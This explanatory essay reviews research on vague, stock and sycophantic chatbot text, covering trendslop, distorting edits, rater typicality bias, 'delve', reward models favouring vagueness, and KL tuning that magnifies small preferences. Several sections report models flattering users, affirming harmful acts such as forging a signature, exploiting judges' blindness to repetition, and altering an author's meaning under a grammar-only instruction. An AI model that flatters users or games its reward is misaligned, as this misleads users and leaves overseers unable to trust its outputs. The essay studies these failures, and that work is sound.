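Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) applied something like the change-of-subject test to whole recommendations. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, the *Harvard Business Review* article that coined the word "trendslop", they gave chatbots seven common strategic dilemmas and varied the details of the company. Two of the dilemmas were whether to offer a distinctive product or a standard one, and whether to use technology to replace workers or to assist them. The models mostly favoured distinctive products, assisting workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term.

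Levina (2026) reports that the choices were almost uniform across "thousands of simulations". IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports tens of thousands of requests to models including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The team also varied the industry, wording and incentives in the prompt.

Accounts differ on whether more context helped. IBTimes UK reports near-identical recommendations regardless of industry or level of detail. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that detailed descriptions of the company modestly reduced the bias. The Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a marketing newsletter, puts the shift at about 11% and the number of models at seven, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is in percentage points or a relative change. More context probably had a small effect, so a manager who describes the company at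 length should expect advice that fits only slightly better.

Trendslop differs somewhat from vagueness. "Invest for the long term" is a definite position that a board could act on, but it has no connection to the particular company. If a budget airline and a watchmaker both receive this advice, neither learns anything about its own situation.

Uniform advice is also a fault only if the right answer varies between companies. If a distinctive product were the better choice for nine companies in ten, a good consultant would recommend one nine times in ten. A stronger test would use companies for which experts had already agreed on the right answer, including several for which the fashionable answer was wrong. Human advisers may not do much better. Fortune (2026) suggests that the problem may be older than AI, and quotes the researchers' comparison of a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior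 consultant".

### Answering every version of a question

An answer can also lack substance because it is written to suit everyone who might have asked the question. "Is it worth fixing my old bicycle?" could be about money, safety or sentiment, and a friend would guess which one mattered or ask.

*No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) found that people and models both had trouble settling on the main interpretation of a badly posed question. People concentrated on specific interpretations and negotiated over what the question meant, while models tried to cover many interpretations at once.

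*DiscoTrace* (Srikanth, Boyd-Graber and Rudinger, 2026), by the same team, studied how answers are put together. It broke each answer into a sequence of steps and paired each step with the interpretation of the question that it addressed, so that even answers with no words in common could be compared. Answers from nine human communities differed widely in how they were built. Models' answers showed no such variety, even when the prompt asked the model to follow a particular community's guidelines for answering. The models' answers were also consistently broader, addressing interpretations that the human answerers had left out.

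An answer can cover several interpretations and still treat each one precisely, but it has less space for each. A 300-word answer that covers five interpretations has 60 words for each, so a reader who had only one in mind gets 60 useful words. Leaving things out is a large part of writing specifically, and people seem to do it more readily than models.

### What happens to an author's meaning

Comparing a chatbot's edit with the original text shows which details the chatbot removed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from a human expert. The team gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so the models' revisions can be compared with the students'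 own.

One student's draft listed four objections: the cars would not eliminate accidents, people would need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the system could not handle every decision. In a general edit, GPT-5 mini replaced all four with a remark that the technology "is imperfect and will require rigorous development and regulation", which could also be said of a new drug or a nuclear reactor. In another essay, Gemini removed a reference to *Back to the Future* and added that the cars' integration into society "presents a complex dual potential". The team picked these passages as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often edits remove specific details.

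Some edits changed the meaning without making it vaguer. A student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer follows, and made it more confident by deleting "perhaps".

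Across the whole set, the students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings by small amounts in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, often towards support for self-driving cars. To measure the change in vocabulary, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of word frequencies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the frequencies before and after an edit and $M$ is their average, it is

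$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The score for vocabulary change is zero when the word frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. In a general edit, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. A large change in vocabulary doesn't necessarily remove detail, but it leaves fewer of the words the author chose.

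In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The team randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, and 28 of those used it lightly or not at all. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for the claim, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a chatbot had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

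The chatbot may not have caused all of this gap, because access was assigned at random but people chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might be more likely to let a chatbot write the essay, and might also have written a neutral essay without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would remove this problem, although including the light users would dilute the effect.

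A neutral essay can still be specific. It could conclude that money relieves worry about rent but does little for loneliness, which takes neither side but makes two claims a reader could dispute. The heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, which are usually easier to check than a general reflection. The experiment is good evidence that heavy use goes with less commitment to a position, but weaker evidence that it goes with vagueness.

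The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without help. If the people who rate answers for preference tuning are as easily satisfied, their ratings will do little to discourage vague text.

### Unusual wording can still be empty

Many recent complaints seem to point the other way. People describe text so dense and oddly phrased that it is hard to follow, rather than bland and obvious. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested this complaint on nine recent models, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. They collected conversations on ten topics, coding sessions on five real software projects, and essays on school assignments. They compared these with human-written film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer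 site Stack Exchange, and students' essays.

The study counts features that earlier research has linked to slow or difficult reading. One is the share of word pairs that never occur in a reference set of human text. Another is perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is given the two before it:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_{i-2},w_{i-1})\right)$$

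Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ words, and the probabilities come from a simple model of the reference text. A perplexity of 100 means the words are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

All nine models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did. They also more often gave lifeless subjects to verbs that normally need living ones, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". In conversation, most of the models stacked more nouns together ("a horror movie soundtrack generator"), put related words further apart, and more often left out the "that" in phrases such as "the house that the contractors built".

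The comparison with subtitles probably exaggerates the gap in conversation, because subtitles also supplied the reference for which word pairs are rare, and one film's dialogue resembles another's more than it resembles a chatbot's advice. As a second check, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace odd wording with common wording. Most of the difficult features became less frequent, so there was usually a plainer way to make the same point. Translation makes human prose plainer too, but it had little or no effect on rare word sequences for two small Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model, so translation alone can't explain the drop.

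None of this contradicts the evidence on vagueness, because a text can have unusual wording and still say little. Another invented reply to the cyclist is an example: "Your drivetrain is quietly renegotiating its wear story, and your maintenance rhythm will decide the ending." Few people have written "wear story" or "maintenance rhythm", so the sentence would score as highly unusual on a count of rare word pairs. But it makes no usable claim about the chain, and with a few changes it could be about a boiler.

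Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are, while vagueness depends on how far the text narrows down the answer. Suppose the skipping chain has five equally likely causes. A reply that correctly identifies the cause provides $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information about it. A reply compatible with all five provides none, however predictable or unpredictable its wording.

A chatbot can also make a precise and useful claim in words that many readers would need explained. Claude Opus 5 wrote four times in one coding session that "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test red, so the sentence means that each new test failed on the old code, which is evidence that the tests detect the bug.

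Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is responsible, because it rewards correct results rather than clear explanations and may put pressure on models to use fewer tokens. To test whether such pressure could change a model's grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, any length penalty made it drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people include or omit the word depending on the context. The model also came to shorten other phrases with an optional "that", but only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce compressed grammar in a small model on a narrow task, but not that this happened to any commercial model.

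Models may therefore both pad their text, which calls for cutting, and compress it too much, which calls for more words. A single model can do both. Wu and colleagues cite a user who found GPT-6 Astra's wording denser and harder to read than that of earlier versions, and a Chinese reviewer who found that the same model repeated explanations in a popular-science piece. These are individual impressions of different tasks, but they suggest why a request to "be concise" could improve one answer and make another worse. Wu and colleagues propose judging a text by how much relevant information it delivers for the effort of reading it. Padded and overcompressed text would both score badly on this measure.

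Newer models aren't always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the difficult features in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the gap was larger than the statistical uncertainty. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's release notes for Opus 5.5 mention users' complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon. Nobody timed readers in this study, so whether the newer model's text is easier to follow remains untested.

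### When a general answer is the right one

Some general statements are very informative. "Most metals expand when heated" applies to copper, iron and aluminium alike, but it would be false if most metals shrank, and a student can use it to predict how an unfamiliar metal will behave. The vague reply about the chain also applies to many things, but a reader can't use it to predict anything about them.

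General answers also suit broad questions. Someone who asks what inflation is doesn't need last month's figure for Portugal. And if someone asks whether to rent or buy a home without mentioning their city, their income or how long they plan to stay, a specific recommendation could well be wrong.

But a lack of information is a poor reason to answer "it depends on your situation". The reply can list the facts that matter and explain how each would change the answer. For example, buying tends to make more sense for someone who will stay for many years, because the one-off costs of the purchase are spread over a longer time. The reply can also be a question. If the cyclist had written only "my chain is making trouble", the most useful reply would have been to ask whether it skips, squeaks or falls off.

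## The view that raters and reward models favour familiar, agreeable and vague text

Preference tuning moves a model towards answers that score well, so a simple explanation for repetition and vagueness is that stock phrases and vague statements score well. Raters may like such text themselves, or the reward model may give it high scores even though raters don't like it. The difference matters to developers because hiring more careful raters does little good if the reward model predicts their choices poorly.

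### How a taste for familiar text would narrow the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that mode collapse begins with the raters. The paper draws on psychology, where people tend to like things more after meeting them often and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Someone comparing two jokes about coffee may therefore pick the one that sounds more like jokes they already know.

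To work out what this does to a model, the team needed a measure of familiarity. The probability that a base model gives an answer is a rough guide to how typical that answer is. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters reward only usefulness. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. The paper's version has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out later.

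The next step is to put this reward into the exact solution for preference tuning, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. The familiarity part of the reward contributes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying that by the old probability gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

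The 1 in the exponent comes from the KL penalty, and the $\alpha/\beta$ comes from the raters, who in effect reward the same probabilities again. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens.

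Suppose someone asks a model to name a garden flower, and the base model would say "rose" 50% of the time, "tulip" 30% and "daisy" 20%. With $\alpha = 0.57$, a value the team estimated from real ratings, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 6.7. Tuning raises the probability of "rose" to about 97% and lowers "tulip" to 3% and "daisy" to 0.2%. This happens even though the raters consider all three answers equally good and have only a mild preference for what is familiar.

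The value of 0.1 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With $\beta = 1$, the same bias would give 59%, 27% and 14%, which is noticeably narrower than before but far from collapse.

The argument also applies only when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes, stories and slogans. Usefulness can outweigh familiarity, but only if the less familiar answer is a good deal better. In the flower example with $\beta = 0.1$, "daisy" would need a true reward about 0.61 higher than that of "rose" to become as likely as "rose", compared with 0.09 if the raters had no bias. People who ignored familiarity would then have to prefer "daisy" about 65% of the time, instead of 52%.

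Zhang and colleagues stress that none of this requires a mistake in training. A perfect reward model would still reproduce the raters' bias, and a perfect optimiser would still train the language model towards it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work that collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Testing for the bias in real ratings

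The argument depends on $\alpha$ being positive. To test this, the team used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, and fitted $\alpha$ to the raters' judgments of which answer was more helpful.

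The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 Base did. If one answer is one standard deviation more typical than the other, the fitted model gives it about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Across all 28,283 pairs, adjusting statistically for correctness instead of matching pairs on it gave an $\alpha$ between 0.46 and 0.49.

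Raters do seem to favour typical answers among equally correct ones, but those answers may not be equally useful. Some are better organised than others, and clear writing may also be easier for a base model to predict. Length could matter too, since raters often like longer answers, and later words in a long answer are often easier to predict because more text comes before them. The regression didn't include length or clarity, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect reasonable preferences.

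In a broader check with five other base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. One of the datasets used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people, and the pattern held there too. But the paired answers could differ in correctness, so part of the agreement may arise because better answers tend to be more probable.

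There is a more serious problem in getting from the estimate to the derivation. The HelpSteer test measured the average log-probability per token, while the exponent $\gamma$ applies to the probability of the whole answer. For a one-token answer such as "rose", the two are the same. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the average is the total divided by $L$, so the exponent should be

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta L}$$

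if the per-token measure is the right one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and answers of 100 tokens, $\gamma$ falls from 6.7 to about 1.06, and three answers that started at 50%, 30% and 20% would end at about 51%, 30% and 19%. A much smaller $\beta$ brings the effect back. At 0.001, the value reported for DeepSeek-R1, $\gamma$ for a 100-token answer is 6.7 again, provided the rewards are on a similar scale.

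The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence about the direction of the bias but weak evidence about its strength. Preference tuning would plausibly sharpen a model's choices, but we can't predict from the 0.57 figure how much it would do so in a paragraph-length answer from a particular chatbot.

### Familiarity can't explain "delve"

A preference for typical text fits the finding that many models compare time to a river, but it fits some of the best-known stock words much less well. Among equally useful answers, the formula keeps the candidates in the same order, making the most probable wording more probable and rare wordings rarer. But many words that chatbots overuse used to be rare. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, "delves" appeared about once in every five million words. If raters cared only about familiarity, tuning should have made the word even rarer.

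Some other preference would have to be involved, and Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for it in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They began with about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. From these they took the 50 words with the steepest rises, excluding words such as "omicron" whose rise had an obvious reason. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write abstracts from summaries of 10,000 papers, and kept those of the 50 words that it used more than the human authors had.

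That left 21 words, including "delve", "intricate", "realm", "groundbreaking" and "underscore". Each form of a word counts separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" make up four of the 21.

Juzek and Ward then tested several possible causes and found no support for most of them:

- **The training text.** "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but no more than about 3 times per million in biomedical abstracts, other research abstracts, news or Wikipedia. This makes simple copying unlikely. But OpenAI hasn't released ChatGPT's training data, so the comparison relies on substitutes.
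- **A regional variety of English.** A popular theory was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that raters in Africa had passed it on. A collection of texts from around the world didn't show the words to be especially common in any one variety. Most varieties had only about a million words each, though, which is too few to measure a word that occurs once or twice per million.
- **The model's design.** Llama 2 comes in a base version and a chat version with the same architecture. The base version found human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites about equally predictable, while the chat version found ChatGPT's clearly more predictable. Something in the later training must account for the difference, but that training includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than 21 words.

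The remaining possible cause was human feedback, but the first test of this explanation did not support it. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, participants had no significant preference, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words. They may already have learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT, in which case their choices would not show what earlier raters had liked. Forcing the words into abstracts where they didn't belong may also have made those versions worse.

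### A small preference for the right words

In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided both problems. They first compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, by having each continue nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" about 125 times per million words and the base model 4 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 51 and less than one. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the assistant's text.

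Some of these ratios are unreliable, because a rate below one use per million words means the base model used the word only once or twice in its whole output. The list also includes "radar", because a few abstracts happened to be about radar and the assistant stuck to the subject better than the base model did.

To find out whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward had the assistant model write hundreds of versions of each abstract from the same keywords. They removed any version containing one of the 21 famous words, such as "delve", that might reveal the study's purpose. From the rest they selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length, each with one version containing many of the words the model overuses and one containing few. These versions were the extremes of what the model wrote without being made to use the words.

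The raters were 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters there. Almost half failed the attention checks or rushed, which left 4,039 usable ratings. People chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. This preference is tiny, but too large to attribute to chance.

An unplanned comparison suggests that the preference for wordier text depends on people not noticing the wording. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% chose it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Readers may by then have become as suspicious of "nuanced" as of "delve".

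Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who have to skim unfamiliar text use certain words as a sign of quality. Someone with no medical training can't easily tell whether an abstract is good science, but "underscores" and "generalizability" sound like words a careful scientist would use. The preference could also come from the raters' age, since most of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and abstracts with more of the words may have differed in other ways that the raters liked.

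This is the most direct evidence that ordinary raters could have started the problem, but it has two weaknesses. A preference of 52.4% can explain a word becoming about 30 times as common only if training amplifies that preference enormously. Llama's assistant version also differs from its base version in more than preference tuning. Juzek and Ward write that supervised fine-tuning isn't known to cause overuse of particular words, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) linked it to a related habit, giving the same answers as other models. When models at successive stages of training were asked for one-word answers, most of this convergence came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning.

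People have extended the explanation beyond single words. Boggia thinks human feedback is probably the decisive cause of the "not X, but Y" pattern, because if preference tuning can make a model use a word more often, it can do the same for a whole construction. As Boggia acknowledges, this is an inference from the research on words, and comparing people's writing with that of finished assistants can't confirm it.

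*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) makes the same case for the em dash, but its results differ between companies. GPT-4.1 used about 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 about 9.1, while Meta's Llama assistants used none. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about one per 2,000 words, so its later training removed them. If ratings explain em dash use, Meta's ratings must have discouraged em dashes while OpenAI's and Anthropic's encouraged them. A liking for em dashes shared by all raters would not produce that pattern. It might instead come from the instructions each company gives its raters, or from the example answers it uses in supervised fine-tuning.

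### Vague text and the reward models that prefer it

The evidence suggests that the preference for vague text comes from reward models rather than raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They illustrate vagueness with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific one begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" and then explains how. The vague one is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

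Vague answers with high scores may also be longer, politer or better formatted, so finding them wouldn't show much about the effect of vagueness. The team therefore made pairs that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to be vaguer, covering more aspects of the topic with less detail on each. It then rewrote the vague version to be specific again, at roughly the same length. The team compared these two rewrites, so both versions carry any traces of GPT-4o's editing.

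Each feature had 100 questions. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a reader would normally want detail. Four reward models scored both versions, and three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) acted as judges. The team compared the choices with the majority vote of three people.

The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and on average they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the questions. The three chatbots also disagreed with the human votes more on vagueness than on most other features. So the preference for vague text came at least partly from the models and not from human taste.

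Three members of the research team voted on vagueness because the questions required expertise, while paid crowd workers in the United States and Britain voted on the other features. The team members knew what the study was about, and experts probably have less patience with generalities than ordinary raters do, so their votes may not reflect what ordinary raters prefer. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of ratings, so they might well share a fault that other reward models don't have.

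But the training data offers some support for blaming the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, vagueness correlated with the raters' choices about as much as it did with the research team's own votes. The raters whose choices trained the reward models were apparently not much fonder of vague answers than the experts were. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and 0.36 with a reward model's choices.

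### How a scorer could learn to prefer what its raters reject

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less. They don't test this, but a small calculation shows how it could make a reward model favour vague text more than the people who trained it do.

Suppose a specific answer makes six checkable claims, each with an independent 85% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is $0.85^6$, or about 38%. Suppose also that a knowledgeable rater chooses the specific answer when it contains no mistakes, and otherwise chooses a vague answer that says nothing false. The vague answer then wins about 62% of the comparisons, even though the rater prefers specific answers when they are correct.

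A reward model that can't check the claims learns only that specific answers usually lose, so it scores the vague answer higher even when every detail in the specific one is correct. If this is what happened, a better-informed reward model or a more accurate chatbot would help more than new raters would. If each claim had a 98% chance of being right, the specific answer would win about 89% of the time, and the same reward model would learn to prefer it.

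By the same reasoning, attempts to prevent invented facts could make a model's writing vaguer. If a developer tells raters to penalise every error without telling them to penalise missing information, training can reward the model for saying less.

### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models' preference for vague answers. They took pairs of answers from the original ratings in which neither was vague, and had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague. They then trained the reward models further on about 1,000 of these new pairs, in which the vague answer always lost.

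After this treatment, the models disagreed with the human majority on vagueness 22.8 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval about 9 to 36 points), and they chose the vague version about 30 points less often. Their results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement over jargon fell by about 17 points, but disagreement over length changed little. Disagreement over list formatting and sycophancy rose slightly, by amounts that could easily be chance.

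A reward model apparently doesn't need to score vague text highly to do the rest of its job well. However, the retraining used the same rewriting instructions as the test, so the models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of making text vague, such as a string of broad headings, and might still reward a vague answer of a different kind. The study also didn't use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot, so it is still unknown whether the chatbot's answers would become more specific.

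### Agreeable text

The preference for sycophancy seems to begin with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because the paper reports each model's difference from the human rate, which was 39% on general requests for advice.

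A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's action in 51% of them. The models also affirmed 47% of statements that described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured users' reactions. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like the ones on Reddit and read a reply that supported or criticised their actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They also became more convinced that they were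 right and less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments involved no training, so this is an inference, but other evidence supports it. According to Wu and colleagues, Sharma and others found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model overly validating. OpenAI later withdrew the update. Its standard tests and preference signals had missed the problem, as one would expect if the people supplying those signals liked being validated.

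But raters don't always favour agreement. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, crowd workers chose the more agreeable rewrite only about half the time on opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy. The three chatbots used as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

The two studies may conflict because the crowd workers were judging flattery aimed at someone else, whereas the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were discussing their own behaviour, or imagining that they were. If people find praise attractive because it is about them, feedback from users on their own conversations should encourage sycophancy more than ratings from paid workers who read other people's. Using chatbots as raters could also encourage sycophancy, for a different reason.

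The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried to write one, but participants often read it as mild approval. The results therefore show that people prefer support to criticism. A preference for support over a balanced answer would be more surprising.

### Stock reassurance needs its own evidence

Research on sycophancy may not explain phrases such as "Your feelings are completely valid" or the Chinese "I will catch you steadily", although the two often appear together and a model can flatter someone with a stock phrase. For example, "You did what's right for you" would suit almost any confession. Cheng and colleagues give it as a reply to "I think I did something wrong", where it validates the user while contradicting what they wrote.

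They can come apart, though. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they read a flatmate's diary out of curiosity and asks whether that was so bad. Here are four invented replies:

| | Endorses the act | Does not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **With stock reassurance** | "Your feelings are completely valid. You followed your instincts, and that's okay." | "Your feelings are completely valid, but reading the diary was wrong. Tell your flatmate." |
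| **Without it** | "Your flatmate left it lying open, so reading it was fine." | "It was a breach of trust. Tell your flatmate tonight." |

Counting the stock phrase would flag both replies in the upper row, including the one that gives sound advice, but miss the plainly worded excuse in the lower row. Wu and colleagues explain that detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

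In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone separately from its verdict. Supportive and critical replies each came in a warm, informal version and a neutral, machine-like one. The verdict affected ratings of quality, but the tone had no significant effect on those ratings or on whether people wanted to use the chatbot again. If raters in general react this way, they reward a model for taking the user's side, and the comforting phrases may be a by-product.

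Training a model to sound warmer may still make it agree with users more, even if the developer wanted only a kinder tone. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks and were more likely to affirm false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

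Company measurements don't always separate them either. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and on its scale from 1 to 10 Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, down from 1.77 for Opus 5. The newer model could have scored lower by endorsing fewer bad ideas, opening fewer answers with a compliment, or apologising less.

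## The view that optimisation magnifies small preferences

In Juzek and Ward's experiment, raters chose the abstracts with more of the favoured words only 52.4% of the time. Yet Llama's assistant version used "underscore" about 30 times as often as the base version. People who blame optimisation explain both findings by arguing that training can turn raters' slight, harmless preference for a phrase into a fixed habit.

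### Scoring one answer at a time

A reward model scores each answer on its own. If "Great question!" makes an answer slightly more pleasant, it raises the score by the same small amount in the first answer and in the millionth, because the score doesn't reflect how often the language model has used the phrase before. Max Spero described this gap to Wired, in the remark Wilkins quotes about the tenth appearance of a good phrase.

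The problem is less severe within one conversation, because the prompt includes the earlier turns and a reward model could learn to mark down a compliment that the user has already received three times. The prompt doesn't include other users' conversations, so the reward model can't mark down a phrase for being common across them. A person who asks a single question loses nothing if strangers get the same opening, so the slightly better phrase may be the best choice for that person, even though the same choice repeated for every user makes the openings identical.

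*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that models often exploit judges' insensitivity to repeated wording. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on rubric scores, its score for repeated word sequences rose modestly, from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's own method, which introduces material in stages and rewards answers for beating other answers, brought the score down to 7.52. Because that method changed two things at once, it is unclear how much the comparisons helped.

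### How a 50.5% preference becomes 88%

The exact solution for preference tuning shows how much a small difference in score can matter. Suppose a model introduces warnings with "It's worth noting" half the time and "Note that" the other half, and the reward model scores the first phrasing 0.02 higher. Under the standard assumption about raters, this gap means they would choose the first phrasing 50.5% of the time, a preference too weak for them to notice in themselves.

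Tuning multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by $\exp(0.02/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the split goes from 50–50 to about 88–12. Other values of $\beta$ give very different results:

| $\beta$ | "It's worth noting" | "Note that" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | about 1 in 500 million |

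The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but here it is too small. With $\beta$ at 0.01, moving from 50% to 88% raises the average score by 0.0076 and incurs a penalty of 0.0033. Going to 100% would raise the score by 0.01 and incur a penalty of 0.0069, which is a smaller net gain, so the optimum is 88%. *ARMOR* gives the general reason. A model is penalised for writing things that the reference model would rarely have written, but there is no separate penalty for dropping acceptable things. The penalty is therefore small when a model always uses a phrase that the reference model already used half the time.

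The same arithmetic can reconcile Juzek and Ward's two findings. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096, and with a $\beta$ of about 0.03, that gap would make a rare wording 30 times as common. This is only a rough check, because the raters compared abstracts that differed in many words, and their preference for "underscore" alone was probably weaker.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the argument in general form in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and at a $\beta$ of 0.001 the optimal model gives effectively one answer. They stress that the collapsed model is the optimum of the objective. On this view, a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

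*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that any answer with a nonzero probability before tuning still has one afterwards. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be so small, such as 1 in 500 million, that in practice users would never see the answer.

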